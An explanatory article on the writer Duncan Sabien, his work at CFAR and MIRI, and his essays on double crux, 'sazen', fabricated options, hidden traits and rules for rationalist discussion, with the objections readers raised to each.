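# Duncan Sabien's essays on rationality and writing on AI risk

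## Sabien's career and the teaching behind the essays

Duncan Sabien is an essayist and teacher who writes about how people reason, how they misunderstand one another and how they could argue better. Sabien taught reasoning techniques at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and ran its curriculum. Sabien also worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and published essays on the website LessWrong and later in the newsletter Homo Sabiens.

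LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason and argue more accurately. Members post essays, and readers comment and vote on them. The site's head administrator recounts in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that users once voted on whether to close the site and keep it as an archive or relaunch it on a new platform, and chose the relaunch.

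CFAR is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops lasting four and a half days. In December 2016, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, co-founder Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong a new focus on AI safety. Salamon also sits on the board of MIRI, which was co-founded by the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its makers or humanity want, and has since moved much of its effort to communication and policy. MIRI holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and it supports an international agreement against doing so. It explains its reasoning to newcomers in *The Problem*.

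### From CFAR to MIRI

By late 2016 Sabien was teaching at CFAR and writing up its techniques for outsiders. One write-up, Sabien's *Double Crux* (2016), drew replies on LessWrong at the start of December 2016, although a bibliographic record lists it as Sabien (2017), *Double crux*, dated 2 January. Sabien became CFAR's Curriculum Director and wrote its Participant Handbook, but had left by 2020, when CFAR released the book to the public. In the announcement, *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all*, Sabien mentions further chapters that "didn't get written before CFAR let me go".

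Sabien's later essays for LessWrong include *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a proposed set of rules for discussion. Sabien now publishes new work on the newsletter platform Substack instead, where paid subscriptions make the writing possible, according to a note at the top of *Social Dark Matter*, an essay about things that are more common than they look because people hide them. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Sabien's newsletter, Homo Sabiens, as three years old, with 115 issues and hundreds of paying subscribers. Most of its recent titles concern thinking and conversation. One, "Stop Asking, Start Doing", answers people who have just heard about the dangers of AI and want to know what to do.

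Sabien's work for MIRI was public by 14 March 2025, when the institute's blog published Sabien's essay *Takeover Not Required* (2025) in a series in which writers speak for themselves and not for MIRI. Sabien also posted the institute's call for advertisements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Late that year Sabien answered donors' questions under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time. Sabien identified there as someone who "currently works for MIRI" and had held various positions in it, without naming them, and deferred to Yudkowsky, Soares and the other senior researchers on technical questions. The publicly visible part of the job was communication. MIRI's *Team* page did not list Sabien in May 2026, so the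 job had probably ended by then.

### The CFAR Participant Handbook

The Handbook began as worksheets and notes that workshop participants took home, so that they did not have to take their own notes during the sessions. Sabien rewrote the original work of Salamon, Kenzie Ashkie, Val Smith, Dan Keys and other CFAR staff in a single voice. Sabien mentioned in a LessWrong comment that Lightcone, the organisation that runs the site, also paid for a rewrite.

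Most of the book consists of named techniques. Trigger-action planning ties a specific cue to a specific action ("when I sit down at my desk, I write down the day's first task"); psychologists study the same thing as implementation intentions. The "inner simulator" is CFAR's term for what a person actually expects to happen, which may differ from what they say they believe. CFAR writes in its announcement *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* that it took trigger-action planning from the academic literature and developed other techniques, including double crux, itself. It adapted Focusing, a practice of attending to bodily feelings until words for them come, from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin.

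On its *CFAR Handbook* page, CFAR describes the book as reference material for people who have already attended a workshop, and warns that it was never meant as a stand-alone guide. CFAR says "We don't know" what happens when other people read it, because they seldom report back. It guesses that usually not much happens, just as reading about how to swing a racket does little for one's tennis. It also doesn't know whether reading the book before a workshop helps or spoils the experience. It advises readers to check each technique against their own experience and drop whatever seems like a bad idea. The introduction to the LessWrong edition describes the text as a "historical artifact" from about 2017.

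### How double crux works

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's position in a disagreement. Suppose one person believes A, for instance that middle school students should wear uniforms, and another believes that A is false. In the version of the essay that CFAR hosts, Sabien defines a double crux as a second statement, B, that the two also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The first would give up A on learning that B is false, and the second would accept A on learning that B is true. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it is still too vague, the pair can look for a crux of B, and repeat this until they reach something they can research or test.

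The Handbook's procedure starts with two people finding a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. They then define their terms and pick a specific case. "Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday" is easier to examine than "Steve should be more sociable". Each person searches for cruxes, preferably alone at first, and they compare lists. When they have a candidate, they each "resonate" by imagining the question settled one way and then the other, and checking for any hesitation that the candidate doesn't capture. They repeat the process as needed.

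In the comments on LessWrong, a CFAR staff member who signed as Dan listed whether two housemates should have music at a dinner party as one of the disagreements that suit the technique. Dan did not develop the example, but it could continue with housemates called Nina, who wants music, and Omar, who does not. They first establish that they are talking about playing Nina's playlist on the dining-room speaker while eight people eat. Each then writes down what would change their mind. Nina wants music because the guests are mostly strangers and she thinks a quiet room would make them stiff, but she would drop the idea if music stopped people from talking. Omar remembers a dinner at which he could not follow a word from the far end of the table, but he would have no objection if people could hear one another.

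That gives them B, the claim that two people at opposite ends of the table can talk in normal voices with the playlist loud enough to notice. Nina believes B and Omar doubts it. Before they test it, Omar imagines the dinner with music playing and every word audible, and finds that he would still mind songs with lyrics. Nina doesn't care about lyrics, so they settle on instrumental pieces. They start the playlist, turn on a talk-radio programme to stand in for the other guests, and sit at the two ends of the table. They can hear each other only when the music is too faint to notice, so B is false and Nina gives up on having music. Omar would have agreed to the music if the test had shown that B was true.

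Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone tests it, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. One reader on LessWrong asked how B could explain anything if A is false whenever B is false and true whenever B is true, since that makes them logically equivalent. Sabien at first resisted the word "equivalent", which he took to mean identical in every respect, but accepted the point once another reader explained that it meant only that the two statements are true or false together. Dan gave a more useful reply, which was that a belief in uniforms depends on B and on many other conditions that neither side disputes, such as uniforms being affordable and not hindering learning. The equivalence holds only for these two people and only while those other conditions stay fixed. Finding B is still useful despite the equivalence, because Nina and Omar can check B with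 a speaker and two chairs but have no such check for "there should be music".

Sabien says the technique requires humility about one's own beliefs, an assumption of good faith, confidence that well-defined questions have true answers, and curiosity. Sabien also distinguishes a strong version, in which both people know the method and agree to use it, from a weak version, in which one person tries to improve the conversation alone. The weak version can go badly, because a proposal to talk about the reasons behind each other's beliefs sounds like a trap to an angry opponent. Sabien recommends asking sincerely what the other person sees that one does not, and preparing by recalling times one was embarrassingly wrong.

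### Evidence and objections

Sabien shared credit for double crux, naming Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Salamon among those who had experimented with it. CFAR was confident enough in the method for Salamon to announce a small spinoff, Convergence, in which Galef would host double crux conversations with people in technology and academia. CFAR based this confidence on its own experience. Sabien reported that even clumsy attempts seemed to increase understanding and reduce conflict, but he admitted that the search for cruxes was the weakest part of the teaching and involved "some form of magic" that the staff had not identified.

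Readers who tried double crux reported mixed results. At a Chicago meetup, pairs spent about 15 minutes on their first double crux, after which most of the conversations drifted. Several apparent disagreements disappeared once the pair clarified a word. One participant conceded every factual question about cryonics (freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later) but still felt doubtful. Another changed his mind about public schools but could not reconstruct an argument for the change that convinced him. The organiser still judged the method useful, but noted that hardly anyone had followed the written tips. About two years later, a second group spent up to an hour defining "objective moral truth" and reached a crux after roughly an hour and a half. Neither account compares double crux with an ordinary careful conversation, so they don't show whether the method works better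 than one.

Sabien offered to bet $100 that no better way of navigating disagreement would appear within five years, as judged by 30 randomly chosen active LessWrong users. The bet would have measured the method's reputation among the people most likely to admire it. The reader who had asked for a wager would have accepted if the judges came from the general population, but not if they were LessWrong users, and complained that CFAR mostly taught such people to talk to one another. Sabien replied that this was false in practice.

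Many disagreements have no single crux. As one reader pointed out, a belief often rests on several smaller ones, and Sabien's essay allows for a person with "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Refuting three of the eight would not change this person's conclusion, since five would remain, but refuting a fourth would overturn it. Sabien advises such people to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. This is honest advice, but the method gives them no further procedure to follow, and judgements about politics or careers very often rest on several cruxes in this way.

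Another reader objected to the uniforms example itself, arguing that a "should" question has no objectively true answer until someone states whose benefit counts. Sabien agreed that "should" is often a trap and recommended translating it into a claim about consequences, since people will go on using the word in real conversations. Translation clears up ambiguity, but it helps less when two people agree on every consequence and weigh them differently, or when they accept different kinds of evidence, such as experiment and religious faith, which a third reader asked about.

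One reader also questioned whether the crux itself helps, suggesting that people may simply talk better once they have a goal other than winning. Sabien conceded that much of the value comes from this change of attitude, but agreed with another commenter that a crux also makes it harder to switch arguments halfway through. If both points are right, a good double crux conversation is only weak evidence that searching for cruxes helps. The technique looks most promising where Dan placed it, among people who must act on the answer, who each know things the other does not, and who have not yet worked out why they believe what they do.

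### From the workshops to the essays

Sabien kept the workshop habit of naming each mental move when writing essays, but one reader of *Double Crux* complained that Sabien mentioned trigger-action plans and the inner simulator as if everyone knew them, which made LessWrong look like a clique. Sabien continued to coin terms but usually devoted a whole essay to each.

The essays' close attention to what happens in the mind from one moment to the next also comes from this teaching. In the uniforms example, a speaker claims that uniforms would halve bullying, pauses, notices a doubt, and retreats to a narrower claim about overt bullying. Asked how to notice when a conversation has become too abstract, Sabien suggested reversing one's own claim and treating it as still too vague if the opposite sounds just as reasonable. Written descriptions of such small mental acts are easy to misread. CFAR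 warned that someone who practised a technique from the numbered steps alone might do something its teachers would not recognise. Sabien later coined the word "sazen" for a phrase that reminds people of an idea they already understand but misleads people who do not understand it.

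## Essays on misunderstanding and judgement

The idea behind the word "sazen" came from a conversation between Sabien and Logan Strohl, a writer who had spent about ten years developing and teaching a method of observation they call naturalism. When Sabien asked for a brief description, Strohl answered, "I totally can, but you'll get the wrong idea." The description was that knowing the territory takes direct and patient observation. Strohl then wrote about 14,000 words explaining what the parts of that sentence meant and, more importantly, what they did not mean.

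### Summaries that work only for experts

Sabien defines a sazen as a word or phrase that accurately summarises a concept but does not give a newcomer enough information to reconstruct it or tell it apart from similar ones. One of his examples is a classroom exercise in which students write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and the teacher follows them literally. An instruction to put peanut butter on one slice and jelly on the other, then stick them together, sounds complete to anyone who has made the sandwich. But the teacher could also follow it by standing a whole jar on each slice, or by sticking the slices together with the filling on the outside.

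The error starts with a speaker who already understands the idea. They check the sentence against what they know, find that it matches, and forget what it was like not to know. The sentence is ordinary English, so the listener has no trouble with it either and fills the gaps with their own assumptions. Sabien calls this a "double illusion of transparency", since both people think the listener has understood. People often misunderstand proverbs this way. A teenager understands "don't cut off your nose to spite your face" well enough to explain it, but usually has to make the mistake before seeing why anyone bothers to say it. Sabien thinks the proverb still helps then, because the teenager recognises a known pattern after one mistake instead of several.

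Sabien suggests that a speaker either write the long version, as Strohl did, or offer the short one with a warning that it will probably mislead. He found that the warning made people less sure of the wrong meaning but did not help them find the intended one.

The sharpest objection came from a reader of an early draft, who asked what the new word "sazen" added to "lossy compression", the technical term for shrinking a file by discarding detail. Sabien thought the question so good that he took the draft down after twelve minutes. He eventually answered that a low-resolution photograph of a face still looks like the face, whereas a sazen may not resemble the original at all. He tells students of freerunning (acrobatic movement through a city) that a backflip means jumping high, throwing the hands straight up and bringing the knees to the hands. This description is accurate, but it also fits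 many other movements, some of them lethal.

The answer is good but incomplete, because many compressed files are also useless without the right software, and a novice is in much the same position. But someone who opens a file with the wrong software sees gibberish and knows something has gone wrong, while the novice sees a sensible sentence. The useful part of the concept is therefore the listener's misplaced confidence, so the same sentence can be a sazen for one audience and a full explanation for another.

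In LessWrong's annual review, where users reassess older posts, one reviewer wrote that the word "sazen" had changed how they phrased their main points. They also wrote that slogans such as "control the centre of the board" in chess are more incomplete than misleading, and that the essay doesn't explain how to pass on the knowledge itself. Sabien's evidence is introspective. He had caught himself about to utter a sazen at least six times in the month before writing, but he offers no test of whether warnings help anyone else.

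Readers have also misunderstood Sabien's own titles. One ignored "split and commit" for a while because it sounded like "disagree and commit", which means something else. Another took "fabricated options" to mean a rhetorical trick, when Sabien mostly means an honest mistake.

### Options that could not exist

In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*, Sabien describes people who reject a real but unpleasant choice because they are comparing it with something impossible. His first example is a world exactly like ours except that gyroscopes do nothing strange. Such a world is easy to picture, but a good physicist could show that it contradicts itself. It seems coherent only because the person imagining it has skipped the details without noticing. Sabien adds that people also have a motive for this mistake, because when they feel pushed towards a painful choice, they flinch and accept the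 nearest pleasant story.

The fantasy may be of a real action with impossible consequences or of an action that was never available. Either can lead a person to turn down the best real option and end up with something worse.

Sabien's main example is a law against price gouging. A flood makes toilet paper much harder to deliver, and the price rises to $100 a roll. Lawmakers think they can choose between that price and the normal one, but passing a law doesn't make delivery any easier. Sabien says the real choice is usually between expensive toilet paper and none. He allows that better-designed laws can do some good, and that people can often create a third option once they see the constraints.

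A commenter called Shmi objected that most people do not weigh consequences, and that "price gouging is unfair" is enough to pass a law. Another reader added that lawmakers may understand the effects and ban gouging anyway because voters reward them for it. Sabien called Shmi's point excellent and replied that he wanted readers to judge proposals by their consequences, whether or not the people proposing them did so. This defends his method but somewhat weakens his diagnosis, because lawmakers who are expressing disapproval or looking for votes have not fabricated an option, and pointing out the empty shelves won't change their minds.

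The comments also cast doubt on Sabien's corrected list of choices, and show that someone correcting a list of fabricated options can leave out real ones. One reader compared price limits to banks limiting withdrawals during a panic, and thought governments should deliver emergency supplies themselves. Another pointed out that shops unable to raise prices often limit how much each customer can buy. Others defended high prices because they discourage hoarding and attract goods from elsewhere. Sabien cites no data on how any actual price cap affected supplies, so the essay cannot settle the dispute.

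A more general difficulty is that the gyroscope world is impossible, while most of Sabien's other examples are only unlikely to work out. In one, a friend is exhausting themselves to support a partner with severe mental health problems, and believes the choice is to save the partner or watch them drown. Sabien originally wrote that saving the partner was clearly not a real option. In a later abridged version for the website Clearer Thinking, he says only that this is plausible. He also drops the examples about price gouging, abortion and blocking people online. The softer wording about the partner is better, since nobody can rule out a recovery as a physicist can rule out a well-behaved gyroscope. As one commenter observed, people often disagree about which options are real. Some people think a city on Mars is achievable and others think it is a fantasy, so calling it "fabricated" assumes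 the answer to the question they disagree about.

Sabien admits that the essay has little room for remedies. He recommends trigger-action plans for noticing suspiciously easy options, double crux for arguing about which options exist, and "Murphyjitsu", a CFAR exercise in which people imagine that their plan has failed, ask why, and repair it. A commenter, johnswentworth, suggested that impossible options can be a useful stage in solving a problem, because people often find a solution by ignoring a constraint and then try to put the constraint back. On that view, the mistake is to stop before putting it back. This gives a more practical test than the essay does, which is whether someone can name the constraint the attractive option ignores and say how the plan will meet it. Strohl later studied the mental act itself, again by introspection, in *Investigating Fabrication* (2023).

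### Where "good" turns into "bad"

Two people can agree on the options and their consequences and still judge them differently. In *Setting the Zero Point*, from December 2022, Sabien traces many such disputes to a hidden baseline that separates good from bad. A fall from 87 to 80 on a scale of goodness is the same size as a fall from 2 to −5, but people react much more strongly to the second because it crosses from good to bad. People set the zero themselves, usually by choosing words that take it for granted, and listeners accept it without noticing that they could have disagreed.

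When LessWrong was being revived, Sabien wrote an essay a day for a month under the name Conor Moreton, and later withdrew all thirty. He and the site's administrators agreed about the damage, such as broken links. Sabien's baseline was a world without LessWrong, so he saw the withdrawal as making a large gift somewhat smaller. As he understood the administrators, their baseline was the site as it had stood the week before, so they thought he had broken something. He invited them to correct this account.

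Moving the zero can also turn an optional kindness into a duty. Most people think donating to save a distant child is generous, and walking past a child drowning in a pond is monstrous. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that refusing to make a similar sacrifice for the distant child is just as wrong as walking past the one in the pond. Sabien doesn't object to this argument, because Singer states his baseline and defends it. He does object when people assume a baseline without stating it. He calls this a "dark art", meaning something that leaves another person with a false picture of the world, whether or not anyone intends it. The remedy is to state the baseline and argue about it first.

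Sabien credits earlier essays by the blogger Scott Alexander and the LessWrong user orthonormal with much the same idea, and says his differs mainly in having many examples. One reviewer agreed that the argument was the same as Alexander's, but found that this version helped them notice when they were setting baselines themselves, such as when deciding how clean a shared flat ought to be. The same reviewer raised the best objection, which is that cultures probably need baselines, even if they are invented and sneaky, because people have to be able to rely on some simple expectations without renegotiating them every week.

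This objection extends to Sabien's example of an engineer who gets a big-city salary, works from home during the pandemic and then moves to Oklahoma. It is unclear whether a pay cut would take away something the engineer owns, but only because the contract in the example has no clause on the matter. With such a clause, the zero point would be a promise rather than someone's invention. Many baselines lie somewhere between a promise and a trick. Flatmates who have kept the kitchen clean for two years, for example, have some claim on a newcomer who never agreed to anything. Stating the baseline openly helps them start the right argument, but they then need a way to decide which expectations people are entitled to, and the essay doesn't give one.

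### Keeping two explanations in view

Sabien's *Split and Commit* (2021) is about how people think before they reach a judgement. It starts from the premises that things are often not what they seem and that any observation supports more than one explanation. If a friend says your haircut looks good, that is evidence that it does, but also that it looks bad and the friend is kind. Sabien thinks most people still consider only one explanation. Even careful people who say they are "85% confident" tend not to specify what the other 15% might be, so they don't know what to look for that would show they were wrong.

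To "split" is to describe two worlds that both fit the evidence, one in which things are as they seem and one in which they are not. To "commit" is to decide roughly what one would do in each. For example, a news report might accuse someone of something horrible. In one world the person did it, and in the other the report is technically accurate but leaves out facts that change the story. A reader might plan to cut ties in the first case and offer support in the second. Sabien estimates that this takes about thirty extra seconds and says he does it around ten times a week. He accepts that people must often act on the likelier explanation. If 95% of the marbles in a bag are red, one should bet on red every time but not be astonished by a green one.

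Marcello Herreshoff, whose comment Sabien printed in an appendix, argued that the technique needs a third plan, for finding out which world one is in. Otherwise the person wakes up tomorrow, sees that things look the same as yesterday, and carries out the first plan. This gap is serious because, in the news example, both plans depend on a fact that the reader has done nothing to discover. The third plan there might be to wait for the accused person's reply. Another commenter thought that the decision should also take account of probabilities and consequences. A stray dog is probably friendly, but crossing the road takes little effort and a bite could do real harm, so it makes sense to cross even while believing that the dog is friendly.

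Strohl tested the method on a walk to the library by asking what else each thing that caught their attention might be. For example, a building might have been an alligator, in which case Strohl would have fetched a neighbour to check. After about seven minutes, Strohl could do the whole exercise in a second. The plan was often the same under both explanations, which another reader saw as a benefit because one can then stop worrying about which is true. These reports all come from people who liked the technique enough to try it. A commenter noted that the underlying advice is much older, citing the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's 1890 essay on "multiple working hypotheses". Sabien later made a version of this advice one of his guidelines for discussion.

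### Traits that people hide

*Social Dark Matter*, published in November 2023, proposes two laws about what people hide. According to the "Law of Prevalence", anything people have a strong incentive to hide is many times more common than it seems. According to the "Law of Extremity", if people hide a trait because their culture regards it as dangerous or debilitating, the typical case is much milder than the stereotype. People misjudge both how common and how severe these traits are because they judge a group by the members they can see. After the film *Rain Man* (1988), many people pictured an autistic person as a man who could not live without constant care. They would have found it absurd that close to 3% of the population is autistic, the figure Sabien uses, because they would have imagined one person in thirty-three behaving like the character in the film.

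A hypothetical example shows how the two laws work together. Suppose 5% of a town of 10,000 have some trait and one in ten of them reveals it. Then 500 people have the trait, but observers see only 50 of them, or 0.5% of the town. If those 50 are the people whose trait is too severe to hide, every visible case is severe, although 90% of the people with the trait have it more mildly.

An observer can work back from 0.5% to the true figure only by knowing what share of people reveal the trait, and the answer depends heavily on that guess:

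| Assumed share who reveal the trait | Estimated share who have it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |

Sabien suggests that some heavily stigmatised traits may be 10 or even 100 times as common as they look. If one person in 200 visibly had such a trait, the true figure would be somewhere between one in twenty and half the population. His suggestion is therefore a reason to distrust the visible figure, but the range is too wide to give much idea of the true one.

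In the essay, Sabien cites the rise in the recorded share of left-handed people from 3% around 1900 to 12% once schools punished left-handedness less, and infers that punishment had suppressed or hidden three-quarters of it. He also cites Gallup polls in which about one American adult in thirty identified as something other than heterosexual in 2012, and one in fourteen in 2022. One commenter objected that more people now call themselves gay or trans because the social and political incentives to do so have grown, and that "it must be there" is never sound reasoning. The polls alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a doubling in reports of a trait could mean that twice as many people have it, that the same number are twice as willing to say so, or that the label now covers more people. The objection is weaker for left-handedness, which is easier to observe and brings few rewards.

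For most of the other traits on his list, Sabien relies on analogy and on what people have told him. He describes an argument with a colleague about how common one unnamed trait is. The colleague thought well under one person in a thousand had it, because people often confided in them and nobody had ever mentioned it. Sabien had estimated it in eight different ways, some very crude, and got figures between 0.5% and 5%. Several people with the trait had also confided in him, including some who were close to the colleague. This is a good argument against the colleague's estimate, because people don't confide in someone who seems likely to recoil. It is weaker support for Sabien's own range, which spans a factor of ten and comes from eight estimates by one person, whose errors may all be in the same direction.

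Silence also cannot show that a trait exists at all. One reader asked how anyone could be confident that a hidden trait was rare, and gave the example of shapeshifting lizardmen among one's friends. Sabien answers in the essay that societies do not usually campaign hard against something that almost nobody wants to do. But he also mentions the neighbour in the 1600s who panicked on seeing a woman stewing herbs by moonlight. People hunted witches for generations, though none of the accused could cast a spell. A taboo is good evidence that people fear something, but showing that it exists takes other evidence, such as private confessions, anonymous surveys or a sudden rise in known cases once the punishment stops.

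The Law of Extremity also needs a condition. It works when severe cases are harder to hide, as with a disability, but may fail for conduct that people conceal more carefully the worse it is. Sabien recognises part of this problem when he separates traits from actions. He says that someone who learns of a rape should often report it, whereas someone who learns of a violent fantasy should first slow down.

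Sabien wants to prevent the "fearful swerve", in which one discovery wipes out everything a person knew about a friend. He recommends taking ten to thirty hidden traits, thinking about each for five minutes, and deciding in advance what behaviour would be a real warning sign. He suggests that anyone caught unprepared count to ten or take a dozen breaths, since panic that passes within thirty seconds was probably not worth acting on. He reassures readers that the hidden thing was there all along and life went on regardless. A commenter replied that things also look this way just before a financial crash, when bad loans turn out to be far more common than anyone thought and the system is about to collapse under them.

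## Rules for discussion and the disputes over them

Sabien included the advice to keep two explanations in view as one of ten numbered guidelines in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, which he published on LessWrong in January 2023. He opened with a short list that people could link to, then explained each item at length because he expected the short versions to be sazens that would mislead anyone new to the ideas.

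### The guidelines

In paraphrase, the list runs as follows:

0. Expect good discussion to take effort.
1. Don't say things that are plainly false.
2. Keep what you observed apart from what you inferred, and let others see the difference.
3. Work out roughly how confident you are, and say so.
4. Make your claims clear and testable, or admit that you haven't.
5. Aim to converge on the truth, and treat other people as though they share that aim.
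6. Keep at least two explanations that fit the evidence.
7. Separate what someone said from what you think it implies.
8. Let people withdraw or rephrase a point that came out badly.
9. Don't exploit words with shifting meanings. This covers the motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then returns to a bolder one.
10. Take the greatest care when you describe what is going on in someone else's mind.

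Sabien uses "guideline" to mean a strong default that people may break for a reason. Following all ten doesn't guarantee a good discussion. But he thinks that out of a hundred people actively doing the opposite of a guideline, most would have some motive other than finding or sharing the truth. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the person breaking it, who should have a specific reason and be willing to give it. Anyone may politely ask a speaker to follow a guideline, and the speaker should normally take the request as friendly.

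Sabien's hundred people are hypothetical, and he gives no count of real ones. The argument is also in tension with the fifth guideline, since someone who expects most offenders to have other motives will find it hard to treat them as truth-seekers. The two are compatible only if people ask for the reason before they judge. Sabien does advise giving others one or two more chances than usual.

The zeroth guideline is about people who find the guidelines tiring to follow. Sabien thinks careful discussion slides back towards ordinary internet argument unless people keep putting in effort, so anyone who lacks the energy to avoid false statements should stay out of the conversation for the moment. If people complain that they would then never say anything, he suggests answering "correct, thank you".

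Sabien illustrates the guidelines by rewriting careless sentences in stages. Under the first guideline, "Everyone hates the new bus timetable" would become "Most passengers on my route dislike the new timetable," because at least one passenger surely likes it. The speaker hasn't surveyed the passengers, so under the second they would report what they observed and mark what they concluded: "Four of the six people I talked to at my stop this week complained about the timetable, so I think most passengers on my route dislike it." Under the third, they would add how sure they are: "I'd say 65%, because people who are happy with a timetable rarely bring it up."

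The result is seven times as long as the original, but a listener can now respond to it with specifics, for example by pointing out that this stop lost its express service while the others kept theirs. The number also helps. Sabien mentions a group that agreed an outcome had "a very real chance" and later found that one member had meant 20% and another 80%.

The seventh guideline is aimed at "strawmanning", or attacking a weaker version of what someone said. Sabien doubts that even a fifth of the cases he has met were deliberate, though people usually treat strawmanning as a deliberate trick. More often, the listener finds it so obvious that A implies B that they hear B when the speaker says A. The remedy is to state the missing step, for example by saying "I think A leads to B, and B is what I object to." Under the tenth guideline, anyone who thinks another person is lying or confused should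 admit that saying so is rude, quote what led them to think it, and name something that would change their mind.

### Where the list came from

Sabien spent over a year trying to derive a list from first principles, then scrapped the attempt. He instead named about a dozen people he considered unusually good communicators, including Galef, Salamon, Yudkowsky, Soares and Strohl, and wrote down what made them stand out. He estimates that they do these things 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general population and 2 to 10 times as often as the typical LessWrong user.

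These figures are impressions. Sabien could have tested them by having someone score unsigned comments from both groups, but he doesn't report doing so. Several of the dozen had worked with him at CFAR, so the list may partly describe the habits of one circle. It doesn't fit everyone in that circle, because one person he had named told him that they often wrote something closer to poetry than to testable claims, which the fourth guideline allows only if the writer admits it.

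An earlier version was a pledge on Facebook that Sabien and others signed. It excused signatories from following the norms where nobody else did and where following them would put the signatory at a serious disadvantage, on the grounds that "A peace treaty is not a suicide pact."

### Why small lapses matter

The guidelines require a lot of effort over small things, a priority Sabien had already defended in *Concentration of Force* (2021). The title is a military term for having the stronger force at the moment that decides a battle. His everyday example comes from a CFAR class on trigger-action planning. A person who eats too many Oreos finds it very hard to stop once the packet is open, and still hard to walk past them in the supermarket. The person succeeded by pausing when they took a shopping cart and deciding then whether to buy Oreos on that trip. The equivalent in an online argument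 is for calm, charitable people to arrive just as the thread is about to turn hostile.

Small changes can also build on one another. Sabien describes how American parents stopped leaving children in the car during quick errands. The most anxious parents stopped first, after a few widely reported disasters. The parents who continued were slightly less careful on average, which made the practice look worse, so the next most anxious group stopped too. He adds that armies lose soldiers even when they win, whereas in social conflicts the winners gain enthusiasm and the losers stop turning up, so a small early advantage can grow.

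Sabien admits that the story about parents is "a little too pat", and he gives no data for it. It is a believable account of how a norm could collapse, but most small lapses presumably lead nowhere, and he offers no way to predict which ones will spread.

In *Killing Socrates* (April 2023), Sabien applies the same mechanism to criticism. Building on a comment by Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator, he argues that the Athenians may have had good reason to condemn Socrates. A society needs people to build and maintain things, and they will do less of it if idle critics earn as much respect. Socrates could win any argument by asking questions and never defending a position. Asking a question took almost no effort, while the other person had to come up with a definition or an explanation. Sabien thinks one such critic is useful, because somebody has to point out obvious falsehoods that everyone else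 goes along with. But if many people imitate Socrates, the least patient authors leave, critics make up a larger share of those who remain, and more authors leave as a result.

The evidence for this is mostly testimony. Vaniver had asked authors what would get them to write more on LessWrong, and they answered that harsh comments put them off. The commenter they complained about most did not write posts. An anonymous user reposted Sabien's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and said they had more or less stopped posting for the reasons he gave. These accounts make it likely that harsh criticism drives away some good writers, but nobody counted the errors the same critics caught.

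Sabien wants critics to help improve half-baked ideas instead of throwing them out. One LessWrong user, who also found such critics annoying at times, replied that the site could have them as they were or do without them, but could not order them to be more constructive.

### Whose basics?

One reviewer wished that Sabien had called his list "Duncan's Guidelines for Discourse", because the community had never agreed to it. Another user compared the list to a sign that somebody puts up in a shared garden and that newcomers would mistake for the rules. A second reviewer answered that Sabien was trying to find the best standards for reaching the truth, not describing his own taste or a consensus. This is a fair account of his aim, but a newcomer could not tell that from the title. A moderator who featured the essay said that LessWrong was not adopting it as policy, but a user soon proposed it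 as the site's standard. LessWrong's guide for new users, published that May, links to it.

A moderator objected separately to the tenth guideline. He or she thought the other nine followed from ideas that LessWrong already accepted, but this one seemed to be a new rule that Sabien had not yet argued for well. Sabien says it has the least to do with clear thinking and the most to do with how people treat one another. He includes it because people who are told they are lying or crazy start defending themselves, and the original question gets lost. This is a good reason to be careful, but it hardly justifies what Sabien calls "the absolute highest standard". A later reviewer suggested "a higher standard" that would vary with the context.

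Rob Bensinger, one of the communicators Sabien had used as models, posted his own list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, in February 2023. He was curious how much other people's ideas of the basics differed from his. Like Sabien, he asks people to mark inferences, consider alternatives and state their confidence. He adds that nobody should answer an argument with threats or coercion, that people may question one step of an argument without addressing the rest, and that they should ask what a conversation is for and stick to its cruxes. He reduces Sabien's tenth guideline to a line about separating what a person means from what one infers about them. He also used nouns such as "goodwill" instead of commands to name his points, because he wanted readers to weigh them before adopting them.

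One reviewer of Sabien's list thought his rule against giving people less accurate beliefs was too strict, because a slightly wrong model can be more useful than one that is true but empty. Another could imagine replacing any guideline except the zeroth and first with something equally good. If one of the communicators Sabien used as examples produces a noticeably different list, then watching good communicators is not enough to settle what the basics are.

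### Does good reasoning need special manners?

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer whom Sabien had blocked from commenting on his posts, rejected the whole idea of such rule lists in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023). Every motor obeys the laws of physics, so nobody treats "physicist motors" as a separate kind. Davis argues that, similarly, any discussion that reaches true conclusions does so by using evidence correctly, and that very different styles can do this. In a debate, each side looks only for arguments in its own favour, but the audience hears both and so gets a better search than either side would have made alone. Davis admits that debate has serious flaws, since the debaters rarely change their minds and neither has any reason to reveal evidence that helps the other.

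He compares debate with an ideal from probability theory. Suppose Bob tells Carol that he thinks a claim is 70% likely, and Carol revises her estimate. If both reason perfectly from the same starting assumptions, Bob should expect her new estimate to be 70% on average. If he expected 60%, he would be predicting that she had evidence against the claim, and he should already have lowered his estimate. Real people can usually predict which side an opponent will still be on after listening to their argument, so they are far from this ideal.

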